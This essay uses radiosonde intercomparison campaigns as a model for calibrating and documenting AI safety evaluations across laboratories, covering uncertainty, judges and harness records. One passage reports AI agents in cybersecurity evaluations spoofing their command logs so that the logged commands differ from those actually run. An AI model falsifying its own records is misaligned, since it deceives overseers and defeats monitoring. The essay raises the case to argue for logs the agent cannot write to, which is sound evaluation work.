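# Radiosonde intercomparison as a model for calibrating AI safety evaluations across laboratories

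## What radiosondes and AI safety evaluations measure

A radiosonde is a small package of sensors that rises through the atmosphere on a balloon and radios its readings to the ground. Weather services buy radiosondes from different manufacturers, and each make has its own errors. To find those errors, the services hold intercomparison campaigns, in which several makes hang from one balloon and measure the same air at the same time. These campaigns take place every five to ten years, according to the Swiss weather service MeteoSchweiz. MeteoSchweiz and its German counterpart led the 2022 campaign, which tested ten models.

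AI developers have a similar problem. They test how often a model does something unsafe, such as explaining how to build a weapon, and publish the rate. Each developer can use its own software, prompts and scoring rules, so a lower rate may mean a safer model or an easier test. Developers and outside evaluators might be able to tell which with a shared test, similar to flying different radiosondes on the same balloon, but that depends first on what radiosonde readings and unsafe-behavior rates each measure.

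### One balloon ascent

Staff at a weather station fill a thin rubber balloon with hydrogen or helium, tie the radiosonde beneath it and release it. *Justification for high-ascent attainment for balloon radiosonde soundings at GRUAN* (Fujiwara, Sun and colleagues, 2025; GRUAN is a small network of reference stations) reports that the balloon climbs at about 5 metres a second, swells to roughly five times its launch width as the air thins, and bursts. It also reports that balloons of common types and sizes can routinely reach 32 to 37 km, which takes about two hours at that speed. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations agency for weather, notes in its instrument guide, *Measurement of Upper-Air Pressure, Temperature and Humidity*, that many stations stop near 25 km because bigger balloons and more gas cost more.

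As the balloon rises, the sensors measure temperature, relative humidity and often pressure, and the balloon's drift gives the wind. Manufacturers have to build the sensors for temperatures from 50 °C down to −95 °C and pressures from 1,050 hectopascals at the ground to 5 at the top. The receiver and software at the station turn the radio signal into a profile, a table of values against height. Since the software affects the values, a *radiosonde type* means a make and model together with its ground system and software.

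Forecasters feed the profiles into weather models as part of the starting state for a forecast. Satellite operators check their own soundings against the profiles. Climate researchers want a record consistent enough over decades to show slow warming or cooling.

*An assessment of different radiosonde types 2015/2016*, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, counts about 800 land stations that reported regularly in those years, most of them once or twice a day. National weather services ran most of the stations. Suppose a station on one side of a border reports −50.0 °C at some height, and its neighbour, using another make of radiosonde, reports −49.2 °C at the same height. The air may be warmer over the second country, or the second country's instrument may read high. WMO puts the uncertainty of most radiosonde systems introduced since 2000 at 0.4 to 1 °C, so the instruments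 alone could account for the gap. In some tropical networks the uncertainty exceeds 2 °C, and readings that poor make forecasts worse.

The same ambiguity affects comparisons over time. When a station changes its radiosonde supplier, its record may jump, and the jump can be mistaken for a change in climate. Fujiwara and colleagues report undocumented instrument changes in the records of virtually all sounding sites. They attribute this to the network's original purposes, short-term forecasting and flight safety, which did not require detecting changes as small as those that climate researchers look for.

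### One safety evaluation

*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a fairly simple safety test, a benchmark from the nonprofit MLCommons. Each item is a written prompt designed to draw a harmful answer in one of twelve hazard categories, including violent crime, self-harm and privacy. The chatbot being tested gives one response to each prompt. A group of language models, which the benchmark's developers trained for this task, labels each response as violating a written standard or not, and people rate a small share of the responses to check the labels. A grading rule then converts the labels into one of five grades, from Poor to Excellent.

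The software and settings that do all this are the *harness*, and someone has to choose every part of it. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the fullest official list of these choices. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governmental bodies formerly called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The guidance mainly covers capability tests and leaves tests of safeguards and autonomous agents to other documents, but a prompt in a safety test passes through much the same stages.

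The harness first puts the prompt into a template, often beneath a system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before the user's words. If the test concerns an agent, the model also runs inside a *scaffold*, which includes tools, a loop that lets the model act repeatedly, and sometimes several cooperating copies of it. Inference settings come next. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses words, and reasoning effort controls how much work it does before it answers. The hosting company matters too, since two hosts can serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities. Whether the developer's safeguards are on or off also matters.

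The model then answers each item, preferably several times, because its output varies even at temperature zero. A *judge*, which may be a person, a fixed rule or another model, labels each answer safe or unsafe. Finally, an aggregation rule turns the labels into a rate, and the choice of rule can change the result more than one might expect. If a model has an independent 4% chance of giving an unsafe answer on every attempt, and attempts each item ten times, its rate averaged over attempts is 4%. If an item counts as failed when any of its ten answers is unsafe, the same outputs give a rate of 34%.

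If one developer reports a rate of 4% for its model and another reports 7% for its own, the second model may be less safe. The second developer may also have used a stricter judge, more attempts or a different system prompt. Differences in test setup can have a large effect. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) cites an OpenAI measure of unsafe behaviour that could fall more than a hundredfold when the company replaced its research harness and prompt with production ones.

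### What exactly the number refers to

The *measurand* is the exact quantity that someone sets out to measure. For a radiosonde thermometer, it is the temperature of the air at a given place, height and moment. Even this takes some care to specify, because WMO notes that a reading is close to an instantaneous sample and may not hold for longer than a minute in the turbulent air near the ground. Still, every weather service means the same thing by temperature.

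The question "How safe is this model?" does not specify a measurand, the quantity to be measured. A better candidate would be the share of a fixed set of 1,000 prompts to which the model gives an answer that breaks a written standard, under a stated system prompt and settings. Another evaluator might care about all the prompts of that kind that users could write, of which the 1,000 are a sample. The share for all such prompts is a different quantity, and the same data estimate it less precisely. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) reports that guidance AI 800-3 from NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes accuracy on the benchmark from generalised accuracy in this way.

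Many safety benchmarks define what they measure only vaguely. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that only 79 of the benchmarks it reviewed (38%) tied their definitions to an established framework, a regulation or a societal standard. Running more prompts does not reduce the resulting doubt, which metrologists, who study measurement, call *definitional uncertainty*. The glossary of NPL India, the country's national measurement laboratory, defines this as the part of the uncertainty that comes from the limited detail in the definition of the measurand, the quantity being measured.

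A scaffold changes what the model does, whereas a radiosonde's thermometer barely alters the temperature of the air around it. Gertler and colleagues therefore treat an agent's score as belonging to the model and its harness together. The International Network holds that evaluators should always score outputs in the same way but need not always generate them in the same way, because a prompt that suits one model may understate what another can do. Two developers using different prompts may then both report correct results for slightly different measurands. The organiser of a joint run has to decide which differences between harnesses count as error before anyone measures them.

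Sorting answers into safe and unsafe may not count as measurement, since a label is not a quantity. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which maintains the international vocabulary of measurement, asked its member organisations whether the definition should include classification. It received strong opinions on both sides and left the question open in its draft, JCGM (2021). The question matters little for a published rate, because the share of unsafe labels is a quantity. For errors in the labels themselves, chemists already have a matching concept, *systematic examination error*, which the IUPAC Gold Book defines as the fraction of cases in which a repeated examination errs in a constant or predictable way. A judge that always labels a certain kind of harmful answer safe has this kind of error.

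### Two thermometers in a water bath

An invented example shows how the remaining terms relate. Two thermometers sit in a stirred bath that a standards laboratory holds at 20.00 °C, and each is read ten times.

| Thermometer | Ten readings (°C) | Mean | Standard deviation | Standard uncertainty of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20.3, 20.5, 20.4, 20.2, 20.4, 20.6, 20.4, 20.3, 20.5, 20.4 | 20.40 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
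| B | 19.6, 20.3, 20.1, 19.8, 20.4, 19.7, 20.2, 19.9, 20.4, 19.8 | 20.02 | 0.30 | 0.09 |

Both sets of readings scatter. The scatter is *random error*, which JCGM defines as the part of an error that varies unpredictably when one repeats the measurement. A's readings also lie too high as a group. That is *systematic error*, the part that JCGM describes as staying constant or varying predictably over repetitions, and an estimate of it is a *bias*. In symbols, reading number *i* is

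$$x_i = T + b + e_i$$

where *T* is the true temperature, *b* the systematic error and *e*ᵢ the random error of that reading. Averaging *n* readings divides the typical size of the random part by √*n* and leaves *b* as it was.

*Standard uncertainty* is the expected spread of a result, expressed as one standard deviation. For the mean of ten readings, it is the standard deviation of the readings divided by √10, shown in the last column of the table. WMO states radiosonde uncertainties, including the 0.4 to 1 kelvin above, at *k* = 2, meaning twice the standard uncertainty. With a hundred readings, A would be very precise, with a standard uncertainty of about 0.01 °C, but its mean would stay near 20.4 °C, still wrong by 0.4 °C.

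The table includes only scatter. A complete statement of uncertainty would also allow for doubt about the bath, the surroundings and the procedure. Metrologists combine such contributions using the agreed method in the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement*, which *An Introduction to Measurement Uncertainty* (2026) explains for newcomers.

The two means differ by 0.38 °C, and the standard uncertainty of that difference is about 0.10 °C, so the thermometers almost certainly disagree. But if the temperature of the bath is unknown, nobody can tell from the twenty readings which thermometer is off. That requires a *reference*, a value against which to judge both. It can be the value of a standard with negligible uncertainty or, as JCGM allows, a value adopted by convention.

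*Calibration* uses such a reference, and JCGM defines it as two steps. The first establishes how an instrument's readings relate to the known values of standards, including the uncertainties in both. The second uses that relation to turn a new reading into a result. Thermometer A reads 0.40 °C high at 20 °C, so a later reading of 20.9 °C is corrected to 20.5 °C. Applying the same correction at −60 °C would be a guess, because a test in one bath at one temperature does not measure the error at other temperatures.

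Agreement between instruments shows only that their errors are similar, not how large those errors are. Two thermometers of make A would agree with each other to within a few hundredths of a degree, even though both would read 20.4 °C in a bath at 20.0 °C.

AI evaluation has its own errors that do not average out. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) models a benchmark score as the sum of effects from the system under test, the test item, the judge, and combinations of these. One combination is a judge's bias for or against a particular system. Only adding judges shrinks that term, no matter how many test items are used. A judge who is equally strict with every model causes less trouble if that judge scores all of them, because the strictness cancels when comparing two models, but it does not cancel between two developers who each use their own judge.

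### Earlier proposals to bring metrology to AI evaluation

Others have already proposed that AI evaluation borrow from metrology. *Reality Check* (2025) recommended metrology as a foundation because it offers ways to combine several sources of random and systematic error into one estimate of uncertainty. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) criticized "largely incommensurable practices and incomparable results" and called for a general theory of measurement for AI. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) devoted a section to metrology, arguing that improving it would allow more reliable comparisons between systems and smaller safety margins. These works argue for a discipline of measurement but say little about who should run tests together or what they should test.

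The forum post *toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes something closer to a procedure, in which AI companies would agree on shared methods for running public benchmarks and co-sign a joint report of the results. It cites independent crash tests of cars as a precedent. Shared methods would make the companies' figures easier to compare but would not show whether the methods are biased, just as comparing two thermometers of the same make would not reveal a bias they share.

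Another post, *calibrating alignment evals*, suggests a substitute for the missing water bath. Evaluators would train models to have specific, known faults and count how many an evaluation catches. The fraction caught is the evaluation's sensitivity, and a pass rate is hard to interpret without it. If 3% of a model's answers fail a test that catches 60% of unsafe answers and raises no false alarms, the true rate of unsafe answers is 5%. If the test catches 99%, the true rate is about 3%. These *planted-behaviour models* are perhaps the closest thing AI evaluation has to a laboratory standard, though a planted fault may be easier or harder to detect than one that arose on its own.

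*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) uses forensic laboratories as a model for AI evaluators. It recommends that evaluators take independent proficiency tests, run under the international standard for organisations that provide them, with test cases hidden among routine work where feasible. It also reports that neither the criteria nor the institutions for certifying AI evaluators exist yet, and cautions that an evaluator can correctly apply a method that cannot support the conclusion. Governments have begun joint testing on a small scale. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) counts three published exercises by the international network of institutes.

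Nobody appears to have proposed the radiosonde network as a model for calibrating AI safety evaluations before. The IUPAC Gold Book's entry *proficiency testing* defines it as the evaluation of a participant's performance against criteria set beforehand, so a scheme's main product can be a judgment of the participant. A radiosonde campaign also checks instruments against requirements, but people who use the data need to know the size and sign of each instrument type's error at each height, which proficiency testing need not supply. Without that information, they can't correct readings from an instrument that performed poorly.

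## Recording which instrument made each measurement

Correcting for a radiosonde type's error requires knowing which readings came from that type. Each weather service chooses its own supplier from competing manufacturers. WMO standardises the code that identifies each type, the format of the reports and the accuracy that users need, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has recently added laboratory tests. WMO could have avoided the problem of tracking types by making every country fly the same radiosonde, but then there would be no other make to reveal its errors.

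For AI evaluators the same arrangement would mean keeping their own harnesses and stating, with each score, exactly which one produced it.

### Type codes and flight records

Stations send their profiles in BUFR, a binary format that WMO maintains for exchanging weather data. A BUFR message is a series of values, each with a numbered descriptor that defines its meaning and unit. One descriptor is for the radiosonde type, and its value is a number from a shared code table. Each entry usually covers both the radiosonde and its ground system. The Vaisala RS92, a Finnish radiosonde that many services flew until the late 2010s, had code 80 when used with one ground system and code 81 when used with an automatic launcher.

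The older text format had only two digits for the radiosonde type. WMO ran short of numbers and reassigned some of them, so a reader needs an old report's date as well as its code to identify the radiosonde.

A user can tell from the code which readings came from the same kind of instrument, but not how that instrument works. That is enough to group the readings and estimate an error for the group, but climate researchers need more. WMO asks stations to record the software version, the corrections applied, the consumables and the method of observation, including the length of the string between balloon and radiosonde. On a short string, the sensors fly closer to air that the balloon has disturbed. Climatologists would also like stations to archive the raw data so that they can apply a better correction years later, since they may be unable to undo the old correction in a processed profile.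 BUFR has fields for several of these items, but a station can mark a field as missing.

A wrong code can do more harm than no code. Suppose type P reads 0.4 °C too high and type Q reads 0.2 °C too low. A station switches from P to Q but keeps sending the code for P. A user who trusts the code subtracts 0.4 °C, and readings that were 0.2 °C too low are now 0.6 °C too low. The mistake also affects other stations. If a tenth of the flights under P's code are really Q, the estimated error of P is 0.34 °C instead of 0.40 °C, and everyone who flies P gets a slightly wrong correction.

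When stations have kept no record of their instruments, researchers have to reconstruct one. WMO calls it essential to establish how instruments and practices have changed since regular soundings began. Where documents are missing, researchers look for a jump in the difference between a station's readings and an independent estimate for the same time and place, such as a short-range forecast. Detecting a small jump takes a lot of data. If the difference scatters by 1 °C from flight to flight and a new radiosonde shifts it by 0.3 °C, sixty flights on each side of the change give a shift of only 1.6 standard uncertainties, which could easily be chance. A year of daily flights on each side gives four. Real forecast errors persist from one day to the next, so in practice detection takes even more flights, and it still gives only an approximate date for a change that the station's log could have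 dated exactly.

### How accurate a measurement has to be

WMO keeps its accuracy requirements for each use of the data in a database called OSCAR. Most variables have three levels of requirement. The *threshold* is the minimum at which data are useful, the *breakthrough* is an intermediate level that would significantly improve the application, and the *goal* is the ideal.

For global weather forecasting, OSCAR's entries for temperature in the troposphere have been about 3 K for the threshold, 1 K for the breakthrough and 0.5 K for the goal. Those for specific humidity, the mass of water vapour in a given mass of air, have been about 10%, 5% and 2%. WMO revises the entries, so anyone buying instruments should look up the current ones. OSCAR expresses uncertainty as one standard deviation, while WMO's instrument guide uses two, so a radiosonde with an uncertainty of 1 K by the guide's convention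 meets a goal of 0.5 K in OSCAR.

Whether an instrument is good enough depends on what it is used for. WMO advises that a radiosonde at the breakthrough level gives a national service good value for money, but that stations whose main purpose is to detect climate change need a better one.

AI evaluation appears to have no such table, though the need is similar. A developer that must decide whether a model gives unsafe answers less than 1% of the time needs a far more accurate test than a researcher who asks whether a new training method cut the rate from 30% to 10%. The organiser of a joint run should write down the required accuracy for each intended use beforehand, because it determines how many items to run and which harness offsets are large enough to be worth correcting.

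### Laboratory tests before the flight

WMO has long urged weather services to test sample radiosondes in the laboratory instead of trusting the manufacturer's calibration. Its guide set limits for the test equipment, such as a systematic error below 0.1 °C, but gave no detailed procedure. ISO has now published a three-part procedure, ISO 8932.

ISO's *Meteorology — Radiosonde — Part 1* (2025) describes how to calibrate the temperature sensor. A laboratory takes radiosondes from a production batch, puts them in a chamber with reference thermometers, varies the temperature between 50 °C and −85 °C, and calculates the error and its uncertainty. Commercial chambers reach only about −75 °C, so the standard allows a narrower range. The pressure stays at ground level, and ISO cautions that the result is only part of the error in flight.

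Humidity sensors need a separate test because most radiosondes measure humidity with a thin polymer film that absorbs water vapour, and the film behaves differently in the cold. A calibration curve made at room temperature therefore produces systematic errors at high altitude. Under ISO's *Meteorology — Radiosonde — Part 2* (2026), the laboratory generates air at known humidities from 1% to 100% and temperatures from 35 °C down to −90 °C, and compares the sensor's readings with the known values.

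ISO's *Meteorology — Radiosonde — Part 3* (2026) covers how the sun heats the temperature sensor. The laboratory places the radiosonde under a lamp that imitates sunlight, in a wind tunnel with air moving at 3 to 7 metres a second to mimic the ascent. It lowers the pressure as far as 3 hectopascals and varies the temperature, the tilt of the sensor and the angle of the light. Manufacturers correct for this heating in their software, and ISO notes that they rarely disclose how. The laboratory can measure the heating without seeing the software, but it cannot reproduce the opposite effect, in which the sensor cools by emitting radiation in the stratosphere.

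All three parts specify how to measure an error but set no limit on its size. Few laboratories have the equipment for the humidity and sunlight tests, so for those two parts ISO accepts published research as a test report if it follows the procedure.

An AI evaluator can bench-test one component of a harness in much the same way. The judge is the easiest to isolate. The evaluator gives it several hundred answers that experts have already labelled and counts the disagreements. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends such a check on a representative sample whenever a model does the scoring. Like the temperature chamber, this check finds only part of the error, because the harness's prompts or tools may distort the score even when the judge passes.

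### What a harness record needs

For an AI evaluation, the closest equivalent to a radiosonde type code would be an identifier that changes whenever anything that could affect the score changes. Software teams already have tools for this. The International Network recommends numbering the versions of each evaluation and asks evaluators to store the commit hash, which identifies the exact code used, with every run.

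An identifier alone would be less useful for an AI evaluation harness than for a radiosonde. Weather services fly one radiosonde type thousands of times before replacing it, which gives them plenty of data for estimating its error. An AI developer may change a harness every week, and each version might produce only a handful of scores. To estimate error, an analyst would have to pool runs that share a judge or a prompt template, which is possible only if the record describes the harness's components.

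Gertler and colleagues propose such a description for agents. They divide the harness into eight components: planning, memory, tools, standing instructions, sandboxing, permissions, checks on the output, and the handling of retries and time limits. A sandbox is the technical barrier around an agent, and permissions govern what the agent may do inside that barrier without asking. They list the two separately because either can fail while the other works. An earlier template, HarnessCard, combined them in one field. The proposal has twelve mandatory fields for each release of a harness and three more for each run: the configuration at the start, a log of material changes, and the state at the end.

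The proposal and the International Network's guidance cover different parts of what a safety score needs, as this comparison shows.

| Item | Gertler and colleagues | International Network |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Yes, for each role in the agent | Yes, with the hosting company |
| Prompts | Sources of instructions and their order | Prompt templates |
| Temperature, reasoning effort | No field of their own | Yes |
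| Token and time limits | Yes, as resource limits | Only as part of the inference settings |
| Tools and scaffold | Yes, in detail | Left to other documents |
| Judge | Identity of the verifier | Scoring settings and full judge logs |
| Retries | Yes | Number of trials, but not retries |
| Excluded answers | No | No |
| Changes during the run | Yes | No separate log |

The missing rule for excluded answers is worth recording because it can change the published rate. Suppose 1,000 prompts produce 40 unsafe answers, 860 safe ones and 100 timeouts. The unsafe rate is 4.4% if the evaluator drops the timeouts, 4.0% if it counts them as safe and 14% if it counts them as failures. Two organisations could therefore agree on every label and still publish rates that differ by more than a factor of three. Gertler and colleagues allow optional extensions for particular fields of use, and an extension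 for safety scoring could record the exclusion rule, the sampling settings and the judge's version.

Developers who object that a full record gives away trade secrets could still keep a record with some of its contents private. Radiosonde makers keep their correction software private and still take part in comparisons. Gertler and colleagues suggest publishing hashes of private prompts while keeping the originals for authorised auditors. The hashes would let an outsider see that a prompt has changed between two runs, but not how.

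An AI agent, unlike a weather balloon, can interfere with its own record. During OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, agents shared ways to make the logged commands differ from those they had run. Gertler and colleagues cite an independent investigation that found small-scale spoofing in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. They therefore want the log kept where the agent cannot write to it and checked against separate observations of the configuration.

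### A sample record

*What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT's website with OpenAI's programming interface (API), and its method section is detailed enough to fill in most of a record. The record below covers a single condition, in which SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of safety questions, was run through the API with web search off. The last column lists what a joint calibration run should also store.

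| Field | Entry | To store as well |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-5.3 Instant, requested as "gpt-5.3-chat-latest" | A dated version |
| Access | OpenAI's API | Any known serving details |
| System prompt | None | |
| Prompt | The question, without worked examples | Exact template, or its hash |
| Sampling | Temperature 1.0, other settings at their defaults | The default values at the time |
| Token limit | Default | The number |
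| Tools | Web search off | |
| Scaffold | None, one question and one answer | |
| Items | 203 questions, 29 from each of seven categories | List of item identifiers |
| Attempts | Three per question, 609 answers in all | |
| Judge | Match with the benchmark's answer key | Version of the matching code |
| Retries | – | Number and cause |
| Exclusions | Refusals left out of accuracy and reported separately | Number per condition |
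| Dates | All conditions within one week | First and last day |

The first row is the weakest because a name ending in "latest" points to whichever version the company currently serves, so the same request a month later may reach a different model. The same problem arises when a station changes its radiosonde but keeps reporting the old code, except that the AI evaluator may not know about the change. Encarnación and colleagues reduced this risk by collecting all their data in one week.

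The row for tools may look trivial, but in this study switching web search on lowered accuracy by up to 8 percentage points.

### Official guidance and current practice

The main US guidance on recording such settings is a draft, NIST AI 800-2, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, published it in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. It covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results, and describes its practices as preliminary and voluntary. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) asked NIST to recognise behavioural safety as a separate domain of evaluation. The International Network based its July 2026 guidance partly on the draft and linked to that version. NIST appears not to have issued a final version since.

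The centre has changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, it has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. It still issues draft guidance, and on 24 November NIST opened a consultation with *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on measuring how much AI improves people's ability to carry out a task. The organiser of a joint run can borrow from these documents but should not expect them to bind the participants.

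Gertler and colleagues reviewed the EU's AI Act and laws in Colorado, California and South Korea, and found that all of them require documentation but none specifies a common format for describing a harness. They expect more progress from leaderboards that refuse entries without a record of the harness, and from large buyers that require one.

Evaluators today publish much less than the sample record contains. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing, such as temperature, token limit or prompt template. Where a developer and a third party had both reported on the same thing, the third parties had filled in 16.6% of the fields and the developers none. The data come partly from a community repository,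 so some settings may have been public without anyone copying them over. That could lower the 96.5% somewhat, but it seems unlikely to explain a gap that wide.

Two cases from Gertler and colleagues show what developers do disclose. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, describes the tools, sandbox and permission modes in enough detail to fill in most of the release-level fields. But Claude Code does not automatically save its full configuration at the start and end of each run, and changes during the run can only be partly reconstructed from session logs. OpenAI disclosed that its July 2026 cybersecurity evaluations ran without the safeguards of its deployed products. A record should contain this kind of setting, but OpenAI disclosed it in an account of a security incident.

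Reuel and colleagues also found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. When several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in about half the cases. So few settings are on record that a reader usually cannot tell whether the difference came from the prompt, the judge, the host or the model version.

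## Why different radiosondes give different readings

When two radiosondes disagree, researchers can often trace the difference to its cause. Sunlight warms the sensors, cold air slows the humidity sensor, and cloud leaves water on the instrument. Packaging can contaminate a sensor before launch, and the software meant to remove these errors sometimes adds new ones. The errors vary between makes because each make uses different sensors, coatings and software. Researchers have most closely studied radiosondes from the Finnish manufacturer Vaisala, through the successive models RS80, RS90, RS92 and RS41.

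### Sunlight on the temperature sensor

A radiosonde's thermometer measures its own temperature, which by day is higher than the air's because the sensor absorbs sunlight. Air flowing past carries heat away, but thin air carries away less, so the error grows with height. von Rohden, Sommer and colleagues (2022), in *Laboratory characterisation of the radiation temperature error of radiosondes*, put it at about 1 K at 30 km for current models. At night the sensor instead cools slightly by radiating heat. Vaisala's correction for the RS92 assumed a night-time cooling of 0.04 K at a pressure of 5 hPa.

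Manufacturers subtract an estimate of how much the sun heats the sensor, but the remaining error differs by make. The WMO estimated the remaining daytime error at 10 hPa, roughly 31 km up, at −0.7 K for a Russian radiosonde and +0.3 K for an American one. A Swiss model read 0.8 K too low because its software subtracted too much, and later tests led to a smaller correction. If a frame surrounds the sensor, air warmed by the frame can also produce pulses of up to 1 K in the readings.

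GRUAN, the network of reference stations, replaced Vaisala's undisclosed processing of the RS92 with its own. Dirksen, Sommer and colleagues (2014), in *Reference quality upper-air measurements*, describe how. They put the sensor in a vacuum chamber under a quartz window, usually outdoors, with the sun as the lamp. A fan imitated the airflow of the ascent and a pump lowered the pressure to as little as 4 hPa. They opened a shutter for 30 to 180 seconds at a time and compared the sensor with a second, shaded RS92. The results fitted the formula

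$$\Delta T = 0.18\left(\frac{I}{p\,v}\right)^{0.55}$$

where Δ*T* is the heating in kelvin, *I* the sunlight reaching the sensor in watts per square metre, *p* the pressure in hectopascals and *v* the speed of the air past the sensor in metres per second. With 1,000 watts per square metre and 5 metres a second, the heating is 0.07 K at 1,000 hPa, 0.26 K at 100 hPa and 0.94 K at 10 hPa.

To apply the formula to a flight, the software needs the pressure, airspeed and sunlight at every height. Pressure comes from the radiosonde, and airspeed from its rate of climb plus an allowance for swinging. Nobody measures the sunlight, so the software takes it from a model of the atmosphere. The model gives about 1,000 watts per square metre at high altitude over clear ground, and about 1,600 over bright cloud, which reflects light upwards. The software has no data on which applies, so it uses the average.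 At 10 hPa and an airspeed of 5 metres a second, the formula gives 1.08 K, which is about 0.14 K too much over clear ground and 0.13 K too little over cloud.

Dirksen and colleagues could not tell whether their correction or Vaisala's was more accurate, so the GRUAN product subtracts the mean of the two. Its stated uncertainty at 25 km is about 0.6 K by day and 0.15 K at night. Most of the daytime uncertainty comes from not knowing which way the spinning sensor faced. When the researchers flew two RS92s on the same balloon at noon, the pairs differed by more than the stated uncertainty, with the excess reaching about 0.15 K at 30 km. The correction therefore seems to leave out some source of random error. At night the pairs agreed as expected.

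For the RS41, von Rohden and colleagues built a wind tunnel in which the radiosonde turns once every 16 seconds under a xenon lamp. The lamp also lights much of the arm that holds the sensor, because the arm passes heat to the sensor. The resulting correction grows from 0.1 K at the ground to about 0.8 K at 35 km. Heating in the tunnel was proportional to the light, whereas the older RS92 formula gives only 46% more heating for twice the light. The RS92 formula may therefore underestimate how much bright cloud adds to the heating.

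The group then processed 154 daytime RS41 flights with both its own GRUAN software and Vaisala's. At 35 km, the GRUAN temperatures were 0.35 K higher. The gap was just within the combined uncertainties, and no independent thermometer exists to show which program was closer to the true temperature.

### Sunlight on the humidity sensor

Sunlight makes a humidity sensor read too dry by heating its polymer film above the temperature of the air. Relative humidity is the amount of water vapour as a share of what saturated air would hold at the same temperature. That limit rises steeply as air warms, so the warmer film registers a lower relative humidity than the air has. Miloshevich, Vömel and colleagues (2009), in *Accuracy assessment and correction of Vaisala RS92 radiosonde water vapor measurements*, cite comparisons at a tropical site under a high sun in which the RS92 read 9% too low near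 the ground and 50% too low at the tropopause, the top of the weather layer.

GRUAN corrects for this by estimating how warm the film is. It multiplies the heating of the temperature sensor by 13 for RS92s made before 2006, by 10 for those made from 2006 to 2008 and by 6.5 for later ones. The factor varies because Vaisala changed the coatings twice. If sunlight warms the temperature sensor by 0.2 K in air at −50 °C, the film of an early RS92 is 2.6 K too warm and reads about 26% too low, while that of a late one is 1.3 K too warm and reads about 14% too low. Both are the same model, so correcting the reading requires the production date as well as the model.

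Wang and Zhang's *Systematic Errors in Global Radiosonde Precipitable Water Data* compared readings from 14 radiosonde types with GPS estimates of total water vapour. Water vapour delays GPS signals, so analysts can calculate the total above a ground receiver from the delay. The comparison used data from 1997 to 2006 from 130 pairs of stations no more than 50 km apart. The RS92 radiosonde was 10% too dry by day and 5% too dry at night.

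The RS90 and RS92 had larger day–night differences than the older RS80, whose sensor sat under a reflective cap. Vaisala had replaced that sensor with two uncapped ones that were heated alternately. The heating prevented icing, but without a cap the sensors were exposed to the sun.

Choices in processing GPS signals can shift the GPS totals by up to 3 mm of water at a given site, whereas the average radiosonde biases were only about 1 mm. The day–night differences are more reliable, because comparing a receiver's day and night values cancels much of its fixed bias. The totals are also a poor check on upper-air readings, since most of the vapour lies in the lowest few kilometres and a radiosonde could read 50% too low at the tropopause with almost no effect on its total.

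Researchers fly radiosondes beside a frost-point hygrometer, which cools a small mirror until frost forms and derives the humidity from the mirror's temperature. Sunlight hardly affects this measurement. Miloshevich and colleagues used 40 such flights, together with ground instruments, to derive a correction for the RS92. They estimate that the corrected readings have a remaining bias of up to 4% of the reading at night and 5% by day, plus half a percentage point of relative humidity. The daytime correction works only under clear or nearly clear skies, because clouds change the solar heating of the sensor in complicated ways.

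### Slow humidity sensors in cold air

Humidity sensors respond more slowly as they get colder, because water molecules take longer to enter and leave the film. The reading follows the equation

$$\tau\,\frac{dU_{\text{measured}}}{dt} = U_{\text{true}} - U_{\text{measured}}$$

where *U* is relative humidity and τ, the *time constant*, is the time the sensor needs to register 63% of a sudden change. Laboratories find τ by changing the humidity around a sensor at a fixed temperature and timing its response. WMO gives these approximate values, in seconds:

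| Humidity sensor | 20 °C | −20 °C | −40 °C | −70 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heated pair of polymer films, no cap (RS92) | under 0.15 | 2 | 10 | 80 |
| Other polymer films, under a cap | 0.1–0.6 | 4–6 | 15–20 | 150–300 |
| Carbon hygristor, whose resistance varies with humidity | 0.3 | 9 | 20 | not reliable |
| Goldbeater's skin, a membrane of animal gut | 6 | 100 | over 300 | not usable |

At −70 °C, even the RS92 blurs any layer thinner than about 400 metres, because the balloon climbs that far during the sensor's 80-second response time. Goldbeater's skin lags badly even in much milder air. Wang and Zhang found that radiosondes using it overstated total water vapour by 5.4% on average, probably because air usually gets drier with height and the membrane was still responding to the moister air below.

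Miloshevich, Paukkunen and colleagues, in *Development and validation of a time-lag correction for Vaisala radiosonde humidity measurements*, used laboratory time constants to undo the lag. If the true humidity stays constant between two readings *U*₁ and *U*₂, taken Δ*t* seconds apart, it is

$$U_{\text{true}} = \frac{U_2 - X U_1}{1 - X}, \qquad X = e^{-\Delta t/\tau}$$

Suppose an RS92 at −70 °C rises from air at 40% humidity into air at 10%. It reads 33.4% after 20 seconds and 28.2% after 40. With τ = 80 seconds, *X* is 0.779, and the formula gives the true 10%, apart from rounding.

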